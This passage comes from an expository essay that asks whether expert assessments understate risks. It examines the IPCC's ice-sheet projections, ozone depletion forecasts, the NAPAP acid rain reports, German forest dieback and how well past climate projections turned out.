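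O'Reilly and colleagues report that nobody they interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They suggest that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force one, though the IPCC authors could have published the range of possible numbers and admitted that they disagreed. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, came to a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She saw no "shenanigans" and blamed the Third Assessment's overconfidence and the Fourth's failure to explain what had changed.

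Several authors, including Richard Alley, Jonathan Gregory and Susan Solomon, told Brysse and colleagues that the decision was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Critics answered that the authors had given too little weight to evidence from outside the models. Some of the simpler methods for estimating ice loss had not yet passed peer review, but the writing team had seen some of the results. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

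*Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly, 2009) reported that many people involved thought the authors had been brave to leave the ice sheets out, while others considered it a serious error. Earlier reports had given figures, and it can take courage to tell governments that you no longer have one. This suggests that understatement is not always the comfortable choice.

Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, was a party to this dispute. He called the omission "a mistake" in 2007, before he co-wrote the 2012 study, the 2013 paper on least drama and *Discerning Experts*. The findings of these three works may still be correct, but they do not independently confirm his criticism.

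### The wish to speak with one voice

*Discerning Experts*, summarised in a Common Dreams article (2019), gives a larger role to the wish for unanimity, which it calls "univocality". Many scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others worry that even willing officials cannot act on a mixed message. Some may also think of a fact as something that all reasonable people accept, so a divided panel would seem to them to be offering only opinions.

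The article illustrates the effect with a case in which most experts think an answer lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. The panel reports 1 to 10 because everyone accepts those values and only a few accept 100. The article says something similar happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet. The experts disagreed about whether it might disintegrate soon, but they all thought it probably would in the long run, so they reported a distant risk. The article adds that panels seeking consensus may avoid contentious subjects or exclude experts with a reputation for controversy. It recommends that panels stop treating consensus as a goal.

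This account is hard to reconcile with the 2012 study, in which nobody mentioned pressure to agree. Scientists may not notice a norm they all share, but in that case interviews are a poor way to detect it. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require pressure, is that a panel publishes only what its members agree on, so it leaves out the worst case if they disagree about it.

*Discerning Experts* reports no reason to doubt that assessments accurately reflect the views of their expert communities. If so, an estimate that proves too low may reflect what most experts believed, in which case a different procedure would not have corrected it. The procedure is at fault only if the experts knew of a serious possibility that the report failed to convey.

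A possibility can also be left out before the panel discusses its wording. Frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and they release some of it as they thaw. But Brysse and colleagues, citing a 2009 review, noted that no IPCC projection had yet included this feedback. IPCC authors also rely mainly on published, peer-reviewed work. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, about 600 reviewers commented on the first formal draft of the 2007 physical science report in the autumn of 2005, more than a year before publication. Such delays make an assessment too mild when the news about a danger is getting steadily worse, and too alarming when it is improving.

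Omissions can also exaggerate a danger. For a 2019 special report on the oceans and ice, the IPCC used several models of Antarctica, two of which left out the extra snowfall that scientists expect in a warmer climate. Snow adds ice to the continent and offsets some of the loss. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, say that this omission may have exaggerated how much sea level depends on emissions.

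Government approval adds another round of agreement. If 100 delegations each independently have a 99% chance of accepting a sentence, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Objections could come from either side, since an oil exporter may dislike an alarming sentence and a low-lying island state may dislike a reassuring one. The 2007 chapter had already left faster ice flow out of its calculations, so governments did not cause that omission and could only have affected how prominently the summary carried the warning.

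### Five experts and one sentence

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that the sea will rise by more than 1 metre by 2100. Four say 2% and the fifth says 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, and the average is (4 × 2 + 40) ÷ 5 = 9.6%. The four may refuse to sign a text with 9.6% in it, and the fifth may refuse one with 2%. All five can accept the sentence "a rise of more than 1 metre cannot be excluded", which gives no probability.

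The difference matters to a city deciding how high to build a sea wall. If such a rise would cost it $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million using the median and $960 million using the average. Neither figure is automatically right, because the fifth expert may have noticed evidence that the others have not taken into account, or may be mistaken. The city's planners would want to know that one expert in five puts the risk 20 times as high as the others do, and why, but the agreed sentence leaves out both the disagreement and the reason for it.

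A consensus procedure can also hide reassuring opinions. If four experts put the risk at 40% and the fifth puts it at 2%, the median is 40% and the average is 32.4%, but planners who see only the sentence that all five accept may learn nothing about the lone optimist or how worried the other four are. Requiring unanimity therefore favours vague statements, not necessarily reassuring ones.

The effect is one-sided only if something else makes it so. For example, readers may treat a missing number as zero, as many did with the ice sheets. The uncertainty may also be lopsided. Antarctica could eventually raise the sea by metres, but extra snowfall there could lower it only slightly, so most outlying estimates will be high, and a panel that drops outliers will lower its range. Least-drama bias would have the same result if panel members object more readily to high outliers than to low ones.

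Brysse and colleagues favour this last explanation. They wrote that the consensus process "is not symmetric" and steers away from dramatic outcomes. The sea level case can't show this, because lopsided uncertainty and readers' habits could have made the report misleading even if none of its authors disliked drama. A case in which the outlying estimates were reassuring would be a better test, because authors with a least-drama bias should be more willing to keep those estimates.

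### Ice sheets in later reports

The Fifth Assessment, in 2013, estimated that changes in Antarctic ice flow would alter sea level by between −2 and 18.5 centimetres by 2100, as Slangen and colleagues recount. It gave the range covering 90% of the models' results only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, to allow for errors that the models might share. It added that a collapse of the parts of Antarctica's ice that rest below sea level could push the rise well above this range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. Journalists still mistook the top of the range for a worst case, and Church, Clark and colleagues, who had worked on the assessment, objected in a letter to *Science*. The Sixth Assessment, in 2021, included a separate set of "low confidence" projections beside the main ones. These drew on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and on expert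 elicitation, which the Fifth Assessment had declined to use because the experts' reasoning was undocumented. With very high emissions, their upper estimates of ice loss were considerably larger than those in the main projections. Lipscomb (2025) and his co-authors argue that one influential projection of rapid Antarctic retreat was not well enough established to guide decisions, and that planners who adopt such results early risk "whiplash" when the science changes.

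## Did earlier assessments underestimate ozone depletion and acid rain?

The IPCC knowingly left faster ice flow out of its 2007 sea level range. The scientists who assessed the ozone layer in the 1970s and early 1980s also left out the process that turned out to matter most, but hardly any of them suspected they were missing it.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because the compounds are so stable. That stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere intact. Intense ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

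Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride.

The second step needs free oxygen atoms, which are common only in the upper stratosphere. Scientists therefore expected the damage to appear first about 40 km up, where there is little ozone to lose. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on NASA's satellite measurements, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that researchers expected total ozone overhead to fall by only about 1% a decade. Instruments would not have detected so small a change for ten years or more.

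Estimates of the long-run loss varied widely. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who first warned about CFCs in 1974, predicted a decline of 7–13% over a century. The US National Academy of Sciences then published four estimates of the eventual loss if CFC emissions continued:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

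*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the 1979 panel expected ozone depletion of 16.5%, half of it within 30 years. A British government report called the significance of such estimates doubtful. By 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase, because other gases could offset the effect of CFCs.

These estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the reaction rates. A panel that avoided alarming numbers is unlikely to have doubled its estimate in 1979, especially when a British report was urging caution. The later fall looks bad in hindsight, because the Academy published its lowest estimate a year before the world learned of the ozone hole. But none of the four estimates can be checked against the outcome, because all four were based on continued use of CFCs, which governments agreed to cut in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

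### The hole over Antarctica

On 16 May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from their station at Halley Bay. Early-spring ozone there had fallen by almost 50% in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. They blamed chlorine and suspected that the extreme cold somehow made it more destructive.

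The forecast of a 1% loss was for a global average, so a local loss of 50% in ten years does not necessarily contradict it. Suppose a hole covers 5% of the Earth for two months of the year, and half the ozone inside it disappears. The global average loss for the year is 0.05 × 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.4%. Forecasters could have been right about the average and still have missed the hole. They were wrong to expect a slow thinning that would be hard to see anywhere.

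Earlier expectations of ozone loss came from models that dealt almost entirely with reactions between gases. They left out the reactions on polar clouds that NASA's scientists later relied on in their 1992 Arctic warning. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed these reactions in 1986. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the compounds that hold most of the chlorine, barely react with each other as gases, but on ice they react readily and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms. The lower stratosphere has too few loose oxygen atoms to complete the usual cycle, but chemists found that chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up instead. Sunlight then breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine.

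Other scientists had proposed explanations that did not involve CFCs. Some thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. NASA's research flights over Antarctica in 1987, a little over two years after the British paper, established that chlorine was the cause.

### The story of the discarded data

According to a popular story, NASA's satellite had recorded the hole all along, but a computer program threw the low readings away as errors. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) used to tell this story himself. When he looked for a source, he found that it was only partly true, as he explains in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

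The satellite's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect. (One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) It calculated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. Extremely high readings would also have been flagged, so the program was not designed to reject low readings in particular.

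NASA's scientists also noticed the flags. Data processing ran about nine months late, so they first saw the October 1983 measurements in June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and soon ruled out a broken instrument. It then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. New data from the station agreed with the satellite in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's group published first.

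Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, but Schmidt obtained a copy of the summary. Farman was more critical, saying that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was looking at it. Yet he too believed that NASA knew about the low values before his paper came out.

In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether its satellites could confirm the low readings at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a centre that measured ozone from balloons and rockets. There is no record that anyone passed it on to the satellite team. Poor communication and one faulty ground measurement explain the delay better than any reluctance to believe in a disaster, since the team would presumably have doubted a sudden doubling of ozone too.

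The forecasts went wrong mainly because the modellers had not included some of the chemistry. The Academy can still be faulted for overconfidence. Its range of 2–4% left little room for an unknown process, even though its central estimate had risen from 7.5% to 16.5% and fallen again within eight years. But that was a failure to allow for surprises of any kind, including ones that would have lowered the estimate.

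The ozone layer is now recovering. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts full recovery after 2070, because CFCs survive in the air for 50 years or more.

### Half a billion dollars on acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations and nitrogen oxides from vehicles turn into sulphuric and nitric acid in the air. On the pH scale, lower numbers are more acidic and each whole step is a factor of ten. Kulp's *Acid Rain* gives a pH of about 5.0 for natural rain over temperate forests and 4.2 for the most polluted rain in western Pennsylvania, which makes the polluted rain about six times as acidic (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). By the late 1970s, scientists in Scandinavia and North America had linked acid rain to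 lakes that had lost their fish.

In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study acid rain for ten years. It eventually involved more than 3,000 scientists, and estimates of its total cost range from $500 million to $570 million. Riordan's *Acid Deposition* describes the research as a substitute for action. President Reagan and congressmen from coal states opposed new controls on sulphur, which might have cost $4 billion a year, and said they wanted more evidence first. NAPAP's annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987.

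The United States was also negotiating with Canada over cross-border pollution. The talks broke down in 1982, partly because the two sides' scientists disagreed about damage to lakes. The Canadians wanted to estimate the total damage by extrapolating from lakes already studied. The Americans refused because much of that research had concentrated on known trouble spots. The Canadians also wanted to declare that nearly all lakes would be safe if no more than 20 kilograms of sulphate fell per hectare per year. The Americans objected, in part because some Scandinavian lakes had turned acidic at 10 kilograms. The Americans' caution led them to question a reassuring claim as well as an alarming one, which least-drama bias would not predict.

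Riordan took part in these talks on the American side. The ecologist Schindler (1992) remembered them differently in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, saying that the new administration had replaced knowledgeable American negotiators with little-known junior scientists, almost all of whom doubted that acid rain was a problem. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government that wants delay can appoint people whose scientific objections are reasonable.

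### The interim report of 1987

NAPAP had planned its first assessment for 1985, but had still not published it when the GAO, which audits for Congress, reviewed the programme in 1987. The assessment came out that September. Its summary gave the impression that there was little to worry about, *Science* reported in *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*. The summary described the effects on crops and forests as negligible or absent, and the number of acidified lakes as small and unlikely to grow much.

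The number was small partly because NAPAP counted a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5, although studies in three countries had shown that species begin to disappear below 6. Schindler's own team had deliberately acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05 and found evidence that about a third of its species would be lost. NAPAP would have classed that lake as undamaged, yet it could count a bog lake that had always been acidic as damaged.

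The choice of threshold made a large difference. In the Adirondack Mountains of New York, 2% of the lake area had a pH below 5, but 10% had a pH below 6. For the wider Northeast, the figures were 1% and 6%. These numbers come from Kulp, who directed NAPAP when it produced the interim report and still thought in 1990 that the damage was modest. He noted that most sport fish tolerate a pH above 5.5. But he also wrote that the 10% figure corresponds fairly well to the share of Adirondack lake area with poor fish populations, which supports his critics' choice of threshold.

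The interim report also left out some of NAPAP's own evidence. Researchers had examined fossil algae in the mud of Adirondack lakes and found that many of the lakes had become more acidic during the 20th century. They had already presented these results at international meetings. Canada's environment minister called the report "voodoo science". Kulp resigned, and soon afterwards a NAPAP representative withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing.

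Scientific restraint is a poor explanation for this episode, because a restrained scientist would have asked for more evidence before drawing a conclusion. NAPAP confidently concluded that rapid cuts in emissions would do little for lakes, and according to Schindler it had no evidence for this.

### The final report and the law

A new director, James Mahoney, opened NAPAP's work to outside review, and the final report of 1990 ran to more than 6,000 pages. It adopted the pH 6 threshold for biological damage and attributed the acidity of 75% of acidic lakes and 47% of acidic streams in the eastern United States to acid rain. Some of its findings were reassuring. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) noted that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that there was no evidence of harm to crops. In its volume on forests, *Acidic deposition*, NAPAP found no general decline, though it thought acid rain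 might have contributed to the death of red spruce high in the northern Appalachians.

Mahoney called acid rain a "long-term problem" and said it was neither a crisis nor nothing. Both supporters and opponents of steep pollution cuts welcomed the report, according to the Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*. Schindler thought the summary again made the damage sound much milder than the chapters did.

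The researchers had published worse findings than the summary reported, which suggests that the understatement came from whoever controlled the summary. Schindler was not a neutral judge, because NAPAP had disregarded his work in 1987, but the withdrawal of the first summary makes his complaint about the second more credible.

None of this made much difference to the law. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year, by capping power stations' emissions and letting them trade permits. Milton Russell, who chaired NAPAP's oversight board, thought the programme had virtually no influence on the legislation. Russell's *NAPAP* blames the programme's failure to assess its own findings and communicate them in time, as well as politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues. Levin (1992) reported that the board's members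 disagreed widely about how successful the programme had been.

Janetos, in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, recalls that NAPAP spent most of its money on how acids form and travel through the air. Policymakers mainly wanted to know how much damage there was and whether it would get worse. Field studies of ecosystems started later and take longer than atmospheric research, so many of their results were not ready when Congress acted. Any harm from NAPAP's mild conclusions would have come earlier in the decade, when the need for more research served as a reason to delay controls.

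### What the soil had lost

Kulp had predicted that damage would not increase significantly over the next 50 years if emissions stayed constant. He reasoned that because rain flushes most Adirondack lakes several times a year, the lakes were already in balance with the acidity of the rain. The argument works only if the surrounding soil keeps neutralising acid at the same rate.

Soil neutralises acid with elements such as calcium and magnesium, and acid rain washes these out faster than weathering rock replaces them. Driscoll, Lawrence and colleagues (2001), in *Acid Rain Revisited*, reported that available calcium in the soil of Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, appeared to have fallen by more than half over several decades. They linked acid rain to the decline of red spruce and of sugar maples in Pennsylvania. They also found that the emission cuts required in 1990 would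 not bring full recovery within 25–50 years in places like Hubbard Brook.

Recovery has been slow in Europe too. *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification* gives modelled figures for base saturation, the share of the soil's binding sites that hold neutralising elements, at one site in the Ore Mountains on the Czech-German border. Base saturation fell from 19% in 1850 to 6% in 2018, and would reach only 7% by 2050 if pollution stayed at its 2018 level. Czech sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 90% since the 1980s, but two lakes described in *Aquatic quillworts, Isoëtes echinospora and I. lacustris under acidic stress* still have no fish.

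NAPAP was too optimistic in expecting lakes to recover fairly quickly, but Schindler, its fierce critic, was even more optimistic. In 1992 he cited data from Canada and Scandinavia as evidence that lakes would recover faster than NAPAP's models predicted. Schindler was so willing to raise the alarm that fear of drama can't explain his optimism, so the error seems to have been an honest one. NAPAP had not entirely missed the possibility of soil damage, however. Its forest volume stated that acid rain had "not been ruled out" as a cause of future nutrient problems. Like the IPCC's warning that larger rises in sea level "cannot be excluded", this gave readers no idea how likely the problem was.

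### The German forests that survived

In West Germany, scientists overestimated the damage from acid rain. In 1981 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the first large forests would die within five years and were beyond saving. He believed acid rain was releasing aluminium in the soil, which poisoned the roots. *Waldsterben*, or forest death, became one of the main political issues of the decade, and NAPAP expanded its forest research partly because people feared something similar in America.

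Most of the forests survived. In *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, Peterson and Shriner (2004) write that researchers familiar with the data came to regard prolonged drought as the largest cause of the trees' reduced growth. Tree growth has since increased in Europe and the eastern United States.

The fear had some basis. *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains* reports that air pollution killed more than 40,000 hectares of forest there in the 1970s and 1980s. But tree rings from the area suggest that growth responded more to pollution in the air than to acid in the soil, and few other forests were exposed to such dirty air. Predicting the fate of Germany's forests from the Ore Mountains meant extrapolating from the worst cases, which the American negotiators had refused to do with lakes.

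A warning that prompts action can prevent the harm it predicts, but pollution controls came too late to explain why the large forests were still standing in 1986. West Germany ordered its large power stations to cut sulphur emissions in 1983, but most of those cuts came late in the decade. Sulphur dioxide levels in the Ore Mountains were still about ten times as high in 1989 as they would be in 1999. The controls probably prevented later damage.

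Ulrich was speaking for himself to a magazine, and Brysse and colleagues suspected that caution is strongest in groups, so his forecast does not refute their hypothesis about assessments. It does show that an established scientist could make a very dramatic prediction and find a large audience.

### Ignorance, pressure and restraint

Unknown mechanisms caused the largest errors in these cases, but not always in the same direction. Chemistry on ice particles made ozone loss worse than scientists expected, and an underestimated drought made the forests' prospects look worse than they were. Gaps in knowledge consistently bias assessments toward underestimation only if assessors routinely leave out what they cannot calculate and most of what they leave out is harmful. NAPAP's treatment of soil nutrients and the IPCC's treatment of ice flow fit that pattern, which can explain both without assuming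 that scientists avoid drama.

Political pressure is easier to detect than the restraint that Brysse and colleagues describe, because it tends to produce a summary that contradicts the underlying research. Critics could compare NAPAP's 1987 summary with studies that its own scientists had presented in public, and they forced a correction within three years. Restraint would be much harder to find without the scientists' private estimates, and neither the Academy's panels nor NAPAP left a known record of these. Restraint may have played some part in both cases, but the errors can be explained without it.

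## Have climate projections turned out too low?

Scientists have published many more projections of the climate than of ozone or acid rain, and the oldest are now more than 50 years old. If climate scientists have a least-drama bias, their projections should have turned out too low more often than too high. This is hard to test, though, because a projection's accuracy doesn't always reflect the quality of its physics.

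### How to score a projection

Researchers can separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the physics by dividing the warming by the change in forcing. Suppose a model projected 0.30°C of warming per decade and assumed that forcing would rise by 0.50 watts per square metre per decade, but the world warmed by 0.20°C and forcing rose by 0.33 watts. The projection was 50% too high because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions, not because of the physics, since warming per extra watt was about 0.6°C in both the model and the real world.

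Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, used a version of this method. They multiplied the ratio by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to get what they call the implied transient climate response, which would be about 2.2°C in the example. This response is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans take centuries to finish warming. The method works best when forcing rises steadily, since temperature lags behind a sudden change. It also depends on estimates of the real forcing, which remain uncertain mainly because of aerosols, fine particles in the air that mostly reflect sunlight.

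Natural variability is a bigger problem over short periods. During an El Niño, the tropical Pacific releases heat that warms the whole world for a year or so. La Niña, its opposite, cools it. If a decade begins in a year that is 0.1°C above the trend and ends in one that is 0.1°C below it, comparing the two years understates the warming by 0.2°C. That could be all the warming of that decade, but only a third of the warming over 30 years at the same rate.

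Errors can also cancel out. In 1970, J. Murray Mitchell predicted the temperature rise of the next 30 years quite accurately, but Gavin Schmidt (2019) points out in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and his forcing too weak. If Mitchell had guessed the forcing correctly, his forecast would have been worse.

### Fifty years of temperature projections

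Hausfather, Schmidt and their colleagues found 14 projections in papers published between 1970 and 1993 and added the main ones from the first three IPCC assessments. They compared each of the 17 projections with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017 or the projection's end, whichever came first. They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming included zero. They left the Fourth Assessment out of the main count because ten years of data were too few.

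Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, while four had too much warming and three had too little. Once the researchers corrected for forcing, 14 matched. The exceptions were Mitchell's projection and one of Hansen's from 1988, which were too high, and a 1971 projection by S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which was too low. Rasool was the scientist who later suggested that some of his colleagues stressed the worst case to attract funding. His model underestimated the warming because it left out some atmospheric physics, as Schneider acknowledged in 1975.

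Hausfather and colleagues concluded that the models had not systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. But the 17 projections were not all independent. Five came from two papers by Hansen's group, and the three in the 1988 paper assumed such different emissions that they could not all have matched observations. A model that responds 10% or 20% too weakly can also pass the test, because the measurements are at least that uncertain.

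The models may even have run slightly cooler than the scores suggest. They projected air temperatures everywhere, whereas the observations combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at the sea surface, which have risen more slowly. This mismatch makes the models' warming look about 7% too high.

The most famous of these projections was too high. Hansen's group published three scenarios in 1988, and the middle one, which it considered perhaps the most plausible, had about 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, partly because the modellers expected more methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. The model also produced roughly a fifth more warming per unit of forcing than the real world did (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), but that difference was within the margin of error.

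The IPCC's first report, in 1990, also projected too much warming. It predicted about 0.3°C per decade in the 21st century if emissions continued to grow without controls, but the radiative forcing in that scenario rose 55% faster than it did in reality. The report doesn't fit the claim that consensus panels consistently lean towards less drama. Most of the early projections also overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million, so modellers did not err towards less drama when they estimated future emissions.

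Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, judged the IPCC more harshly. He compared its predictions with observations in a 2008 letter to *Nature Geoscience*. A graph in the University of Colorado's *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* shows the 1990 prediction far above the three later ones, which rose slightly from one report to the next as the world warmed. Pielke suspected that the IPCC was adjusting its predictions to recent temperatures. In *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences* (2008), he also answered climate scientists who objected that the IPCC had already published a similar comparison, with uncertainty ranges.

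Five years later, *Global Temperature Trends and IPCC* (Pielke, 2013) extended the comparison to 2012 and found that the world had warmed less than each of the first four IPCC reports predicted. Pielke used the warmest of four temperature records, which should have favoured the IPCC. He had earlier ridiculed Schmidt for defending all four predictions as correct although they disagreed. But predictions based on the same physics can give different temperatures if they assume different emissions. Pielke's measure suits a planner who wants to know how hot it will get, while Hausfather's is better for judging whether scientists underestimate the climate's response.

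Pielke's result also depended on its end year. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found that the world had warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years to 2006, in the upper part of the range projected in the IPCC's 2001 report. By 2012, after several years of slower warming, the IPCC's 2001 projections appeared too high. Rahmstorf's group had warned that 16 years were too few to establish why warming had been relatively fast.

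### The warmth since 2023

The next surprise was in the other direction. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that 2024 was 1.51°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. The year 2025 was cooler, at 1.39°C, but warmer than any year before 2023. The decade from 2016 to 2025 was 0.32°C warmer than the previous one. The Sixth Assessment had projected warming of 0.16°C to 0.36°C per decade for a middle emissions scenario, so the latest decade is in the upper part of that range.

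Natural variability explains some of the record. Forster and colleagues put the temperature of 2024 about 0.15°C above the level that human activity alone would have produced, while 2025 was close to that level. They estimate that human activity is now warming the world by 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2–0.4°C. They attribute most of the acceleration since the 2000s to cleaner air. Sulphur pollution forms aerosols that cool the planet, so removing it allows temperatures to rise faster.

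Scientists still disagree about how much warming has sped up. *'Significant' acceleration of global warming since 2015* (Paysant, 2026) reports that Foster and Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record. They found warming of about 0.35°C per decade over the last ten years, compared with just under 0.2°C per decade from 1970 to 2015. *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) notes that Foster and Rahmstorf found no statistical evidence of acceleration in a similar study in 2011. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that not everyone accepts the new result. The usual error margins may be too narrow, since climate simulations suggest that researchers could reliably detect an acceleration only from about 2026.

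The dispute over what caused the faster warming matters more for least-drama bias. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Another El Nino Already?*, attribute it to high climate sensitivity and a recent increase in forcing. If they are right, many models respond too weakly and their projections for later this century are too low. The Potsdam Institute's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* does not identify a cause but reports that the faster warming is within the scope of current models.

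Aerosols make the two explanations hard to separate. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 4 watts per square metre of forcing and the world has warmed by 1.2°C. If aerosols have offset 1 watt, the net forcing is 3 watts and each watt has caused 0.4°C of warming. If aerosols have offset 2 watts, each of the remaining 2 watts has caused 0.6°C. Stronger aerosol cooling in the past therefore implies a more sensitive climate, and more warming to come as the air gets cleaner.

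Another clue is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and what it sends back to space. It averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. Forster and colleagues write that it has been growing faster than expected, rising about 40% since the Sixth Assessment. The possible reasons they list include high climate sensitivity, changes in clouds, measurement errors and an underestimate of how much aerosol cooling has weakened. Only some of these would mean that the models respond too weakly.

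In February 2026 Hansen's group predicted that a moderately strong El Niño could bring a record temperature that year and a higher one in 2027. Two such records would not settle the argument, because human-caused warming of 0.27°C per decade plus an ordinary El Niño could also produce them.

### Sea level: a good total with a bad part

The evidence that projections ran low is stronger for sea level. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 was less than 2 millimetres. The sea was rising along the upper limit of the IPCC's range. They cautioned that natural variability might explain much of the gap over so short a period. But PreventionWeb's *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated* reports that a follow-up in 2012 still found a gap, with an observed rise of 3.2 millimetres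 a year compared with a projected 2.

Pielke, a critic of the IPCC, thought its 1990 temperature forecast was too high, but he accepted the 2007 study as evidence that the projections in its 2001 report were too low. He made the point in a 2008 comment that he later reposted under Schmidt's article.

Rahmstorf's group found that the ice sheets had contributed little to sea-level rise by 2006. Most of the rise came from the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions. So the IPCC's decision to leave future ice-sheet acceleration out of its 2007 range, which critics of the Fourth Assessment objected to, can't be the main reason projections were too low in these years.

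An older projection of sea-level rise was more accurate. Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues compared the IPCC's second assessment, published in 1996, with 30 years of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), the assessment projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But the assessment underestimated the ice sheets' share by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the projections for the other sources must together have been about 1 centimetre too high.

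This success was partly accidental, so it is a poor guide to the next 30 years. Suppose the ice sheets lose ice faster and the error in their share grows from 2 to 10 centimetres, while the opposite error stays at 1 centimetre. The error in the total would grow from 1 centimetre to 9, with no warning for anyone who had checked only the total.

The projected total may have been less accurate than the Tulane figures suggest. PreventionWeb's *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* gives a rise of 11.1 centimetres between 1993 and the end of 2023, which would make a projection of 8 centimetres more than a quarter too low. The average rate of 3.4 millimetres a year since 1993 would give about 10 centimetres in 30 years. The 1996 projection was close or moderately low, depending on the measurements and dates used, but it was not too high.

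Sea level rise has accelerated since then. The rate increased from about 2.1 millimetres a year in 1993 to 4.5 in 2023, and WMO's *Future Sea-level Rise Is Certain, but the Amount and Speed Are Uncertain* gives an average of 4.7 for 2014–2023. Single years vary widely. The sea rose by 5.9 millimetres in 2024, but its average level in 2025 was only 0.4 millimetres higher than in 2024, because La Niña changed where rain fell. Forster and colleagues calculate an average rise of 3.84 millimetres a year from 2018 to 2025.

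These rates fit newer projections reasonably well. The WMO, the UN's weather and climate agency, reports that tide gauge trends extended to 2050 support the middle of the Sixth Assessment's range. The evidence on ice is more mixed. In *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections*, Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson summarise a 2020 study that found ice sheet losses from 2007 to 2017 matched the Fifth Assessment's most pessimistic projections. But *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026) reports that regional projections tend to overestimate the sea-level change caused by water and ice moving between land and sea. That category includes mountain glaciers and other water on land as well as ice sheets, so both findings could be correct.

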